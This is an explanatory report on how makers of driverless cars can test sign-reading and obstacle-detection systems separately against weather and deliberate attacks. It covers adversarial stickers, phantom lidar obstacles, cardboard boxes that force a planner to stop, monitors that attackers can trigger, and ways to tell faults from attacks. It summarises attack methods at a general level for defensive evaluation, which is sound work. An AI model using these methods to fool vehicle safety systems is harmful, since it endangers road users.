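| Pass criterion | no missed sign in any condition, which limits the failure rate to 0.1% in each | after 240 person-days of search, no pattern fools the car in any of its 30 passes |
| Evidence kept | recordings, labels, weather readings, places, dates, software version | every pattern tried, including failures, with code, hours worked, access granted and software version |
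| What triggers a retest | a new region or season, a new camera, a software update | a newly published attack, a leaked model, signs of tampering on the road, a software update |

The fog criterion puts an upper bound on a failure rate, while the attack criterion only measures how much effort the team spent without finding a successful attack. By the 3/n rule, the 30 passes do put an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate of each tested pattern, but they give no information about patterns the team never found.

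A carmaker can also test the attack team by giving it both the new classifier and an older one with a known weakness, without saying which is the product. If the team misses the known weakness in 60 days, its failure to break the new classifier is weak evidence that the classifier is secure.

A small physical test by MohajerAnsari and colleagues shows how much a plan like this adds. They fixed two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from four distances between 76 centimetres and 4.58 metres. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and networks of the same designs trained with the team's method did so in 12. The test used only one sign, at distances far shorter than a moving car needs. The team had also designed the bars to fool other models, and left testing against attackers with access to the defended network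 for future work. The result justifies investigating the method further, but it is not enough to fill either column.

The remedy depends on which test the system fails. If a car misses signs in dense fog, its maker can release it for clear weather only and make it hand over control when fog thickens, because that condition is easy to describe. But an attacker can put a sticker on a sign on any road in any weather, so the maker has to stop relying on the camera alone, for example by having the car check a map of junctions.

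### Why the two results need separate limits

Suppose classifier A reads 99.9% of road signs correctly in fog and 20% under attack, while classifier B reads 90% in fog and 60% under attack. The averages are about 60% for A and 75% for B, so choosing the higher average would mean releasing B, which misreads one stop sign in ten in fog. The average also depends on how much effort the testers put into the attack. If they work for another month and reduce B's 60% to 20%, its average falls to 55%, although the classifier has not changed.

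Waymo uses twelve separate criteria in its release decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's approval guidelines, and Waymo (2025) says that each criterion has a distinct role. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company's reason, that "no single metric or methodology" can evaluate safety on its own. Separate criteria leave room for discretion, since a company could excuse a failure on one by pointing to a strong result on another. Setting limits before testing reduces that discretion.

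There is still a good case for a single score. A maker has one budget, so choosing between reading signs better in fog and defending better against stickers means weighing the two, even if nobody writes the weights down. A written score lets others check those weights. Harm from a missed stop sign is also comparable whatever caused the miss. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes a method that rates both kinds of cause with one risk matrix, then converts the results into each standard's levels. Its developers tried it on the automatic emergency braking of an experimental vehicle.

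A common unit is most useful when a defence against attack lowers everyday accuracy, as adversarial training often does. In an invented example, a fleet passes a million stop signs in fog on an average day. An ordinary classifier misreads 0.1% of them, or 1,000, and an adversarially trained one misreads 1%, or 10,000. Stickers that an attacker puts on busy signs then cause 40,000 misreadings a day with the ordinary classifier and 20,000 with the adversarially trained one. The defence adds 9,000 misreadings every day and prevents 20,000 on each day of the attack, so it reduces the total only if attacks occur on more than 45% of days. If a misreading at a junction the attacker picked is ten times as dangerous as one caused by fog, the threshold falls to 4.5%, or about 16 days a year.

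The maker can then discuss whether 16 days a year is plausible without knowing the exact frequency. The calculation helps to choose between designs, but it should not replace the separate limits. Attackers may respond to the chosen defence, and a car that misreads 1% of foggy signs fails the disturbance test however rare attacks are.

The maker can often avoid the trade-off. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) trained traffic-sign classifiers on snow and rain that a learned model had made to look realistic. These classifiers did better in snow and rain than ones with ordinary training, standard adversarial training or AugMix. Searching for the hardest realistic weather during training gave the best results, but random realistic weather came close with much less computing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), an earlier work on the same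 approach, also tested lost colour, shadow and haze, and found modest gains in rain and larger ones in harder conditions. A maker can use this training for the weather and a junction map against stickers, since the map doesn't reduce accuracy in fog. The map needs frequent updates because cities add and remove stop signs.

### When to test again

A change to the car can invalidate both the disturbance and the attack results, while a change outside it usually affects only one. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* recommends reviewing the hazard analysis periodically during operation, after an update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats or vulnerabilities appears.

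Makers can schedule retests for a new region or season. For example, if sales in Norway start in October, they need snow recordings by then. But they do not control when a new attack is published. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes stickers that follow the edge of a traffic sign, whereas earlier patterns mostly covered the numbers or arrows, where drivers look. The attack worked on four network designs when the attacker had full access to the network, and its developers also tested printed versions from several distances and angles. A team that had searched for attacks only in the middle of the sign would now have to search the edge too.

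The first step in such a retest is to print the published pattern and drive past it, which takes engineers a day or two. If the pattern has no effect, the attack team has to adapt the idea to the maker's own classifier, because a pattern designed for another network may not work well on it. The maker therefore needs to reserve some of the team's time each year. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists published methods, including lasers, shadows and stickers on the camera itself, and the team can use such a list to find methods it has not yet tried.

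### Stickers in the rain

The plan so far tests weather and attacks separately, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when both are present. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured such failures on ordinary photographs. They took printable patches designed to fool three older networks, added them to 5,000 images, and then added camera-like noise at a fairly low severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values.

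| Network | Clean | Patch | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 29.8 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 12.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 62.8 |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to one another. The patch alone hardly affected it, but the patch and noise together lowered its accuracy by 22 points. With noise added, the patches' success rate against ResNet-50 also rose from 7% to about 30%. The comparison doesn't include accuracy with noise but no patch, so the noise alone may account for some of the fall in accuracy.

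A combined test needs four groups of approaches to a sign: clean signs in dry weather, clean signs in rain, stickered signs in dry weather and stickered signs in rain. Suppose the car misses no clean signs in dry weather, 4% of clean signs in rain and 10% of stickered signs in dry weather. If rain and stickers acted independently, it would miss 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6%, of stickered signs in rain. A measured rate of 30% would mean that rain makes the stickers more dangerous, and the maker would have to set the limit for stickered signs in rain rather than in dry weather.

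Rain can also stop an attack from working by blurring its pattern. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports tests of patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras in sun, at night, in hard rain, in fog and in foggy rain. The patches lowered the detector's confidence in all five conditions, most strongly in poor visibility. The attack column should therefore give the result for the worst condition, because an attacker can wait for it.

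### An emergency stop that strangers can trigger

A self-driving car should slow down or stop when it cannot perceive the road, but an attacker can deliberately trigger the same response.

Railways have already had this problem. In August 2023, someone halted trains in several parts of Poland by sending the emergency-stop radio signal. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* explains that the analogue system has no encryption or authentication and lets any train or post stop all trains within a small radius. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that police arrested two men accused of sending the signal three times on one Sunday morning, and that a cybersecurity website thought it was probably a prank. A password would stop most pranksters, but it could also delay a railway worker who has just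 seen a broken rail.

A harmless object can make a driverless car stop. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for excessive caution in three planning programs from two open-source driving systems. One program, from Baidu's Apollo, kept 0.4 metres clear of every static obstacle and treated the lane as blocked if less than 2.11 metres, the car's width, remained. If a cardboard box sits just outside each edge of a lane 2.8 metres wide, the program computes 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0 metres of free space and stops the car, although it would fit with 69 centimetres to spare. The team found nine such weaknesses, seven of which could make a car stop permanently.

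Wan and colleagues note that boxes could cause the same stop by accident. An attacker can cause it more often and choose where it happens, such as on the road in front of a fire station.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted a phantom obstacle into a simulated car's list of objects detected by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The car braked hard in 41.8% of motorway runs. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. But at ten frames per second, waiting for the third frame delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 6 metres. An attacker who knows the rule can also keep the phantom in place long enough to satisfy it.

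Making the car ahead disappear from the list for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of motorway runs. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced this to 9.4% but lengthened journeys by 6.8%. Under this policy, an attacker who can make detections unstable can slow the car at will, although that is much better than a crash.

Better monitoring can delay such a forced stop but not always prevent it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies software that controls mobile-phone networks and hands over to a simple, safe controller when something looks wrong. Under one attack on its measurements, a monitor that relied on an estimate the attacker had chosen never switched, and the system left its safe range. A very cautious monitor switched at step 5. One that switched only when some state consistent with the measurements was near the limit did so at step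 13, and the system stayed safe. The design turns a safety failure into lost service but "does not remove the adversary's control of the switch", because an attacker willing to push that far could still force it.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor by its safety gain and its availability cost, which is the performance lost through unnecessary interventions. Suppose a car makes 50 dangerous errors in 10,000 approaches, and a monitor catches 40 of them but also stops the car on 200 of the other 9,950. The monitor prevents 80% of the errors and stops the car unnecessarily on about 2% of the other approaches. These figures belong in the disturbance column, and the attack column should show how much effort an attacker needs to force a stop and where the car ends up.

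Where the car stops matters because stopping in some places is dangerous. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes more than 100 driverless taxis that halted in one evening, some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. No one was hurt. In San Francisco, a power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened the traffic lights. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent remote staff so many confirmation requests at once that replies came late and stalled cars added to the congestion. In a test with one car, the request for help would have seemed reasonable. Makers should therefore also test what happens when a whole fleet falls back at once, and whether the cars can leave the traffic lane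 before stopping.

### Sorting a failure into fault or attack

Once cars are on the road, someone has to decide whether a new failure came from a disturbance or an attack. Mistaking an attack for an ordinary fault can leave the attackers with access, as happened at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), software planted by intruders accidentally shut down a safety controller there on 2 June 2017. A safety controller halts the plant when conditions become dangerous. Engineers judged the shutdown a mechanical error, and the refinery restarted after seven days. The intruders kept their access for two more months. On 4 August their software tripped six controllers, and the refinery shut down for another ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

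E&E News reports that the manufacturer's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller to their laboratory, where they found nothing very unusual. But the investigation included mechanical and engineering analyses and no cybersecurity analysis, according to an investigator of the second shutdown in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). Laboratory tests that find no fault are weak evidence of an accident if nobody looked for an intruder.

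Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, explain that anomaly detection software for solar and other small power plants can show that something is wrong but not why. They combine physical measurements with records of how data moved through the control program, so that analysts can trace a harmful command back to its source. They tested the method on five case studies, including one in which it can lead to the wrong conclusion. Investigators of a car that ran a stop sign could similarly compare the image the classifier processed with a fresh photograph of the sign. If the processed image shows a sign that is not on the street, they should examine the car's data connections before they examine the road.

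If the image is genuine, investigators can look at four things:

- *Place.* Failures that recur at one sign suggest something on or near it. This could be a sticker, but also faded paint or low sun.
- *Weather.* If 18 of 20 failures happened in rain, and it rains 10% of the time, rain is probably involved. An attacker who waits for rain would leave the same record.
- *Tampering.* Glue, fresh paint or a sticker missing from last month's images shows that someone touched the sign, though not why.
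- *Reproduction.* Engineers copy the sign and remove one mark at a time until the classifier reads it correctly, which identifies the mark responsible.

Engineers can then estimate how easily chance would have produced the mark. They place the same sticker at random positions on images of the sign and may find that only 3 in 1,000 positions fool the classifier. An accident can still be far more likely than an attack, because the maker only heard about this sign after it caused a failure. If 100,000 signs carry stray stickers, about 300 will mislead the classifier by accident. If perhaps three others were deliberately altered, the odds that this one is an attack are only 1 to 100.

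Further evidence can change the odds quickly. Suppose the odds of an attack rather than an accident start at 1 to 100. If half of all computed patterns consist of small, precisely cut blocks, but only one stray sticker in 200 does, finding such blocks multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.005, or 100, making an attack as likely as an accident. Idaho National Laboratory describes a statistical model for industrial plants that similarly updates the likelihood of malicious activity with each observation. The starting odds remain a guess, but even a rough guess can justify sending someone to look at the sign.

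Some failures are not confined to one location. Wuhan police attributed the stopped taxis to a "system malfunction" in a preliminary finding and gave no details. More than 100 taxis stopped on the same evening, so they probably shared a cause, such as a server, a network or a software update. Any of these can fail by accident or because of an intruder, and investigators would need the operator's access records as well as its error logs to tell which happened.
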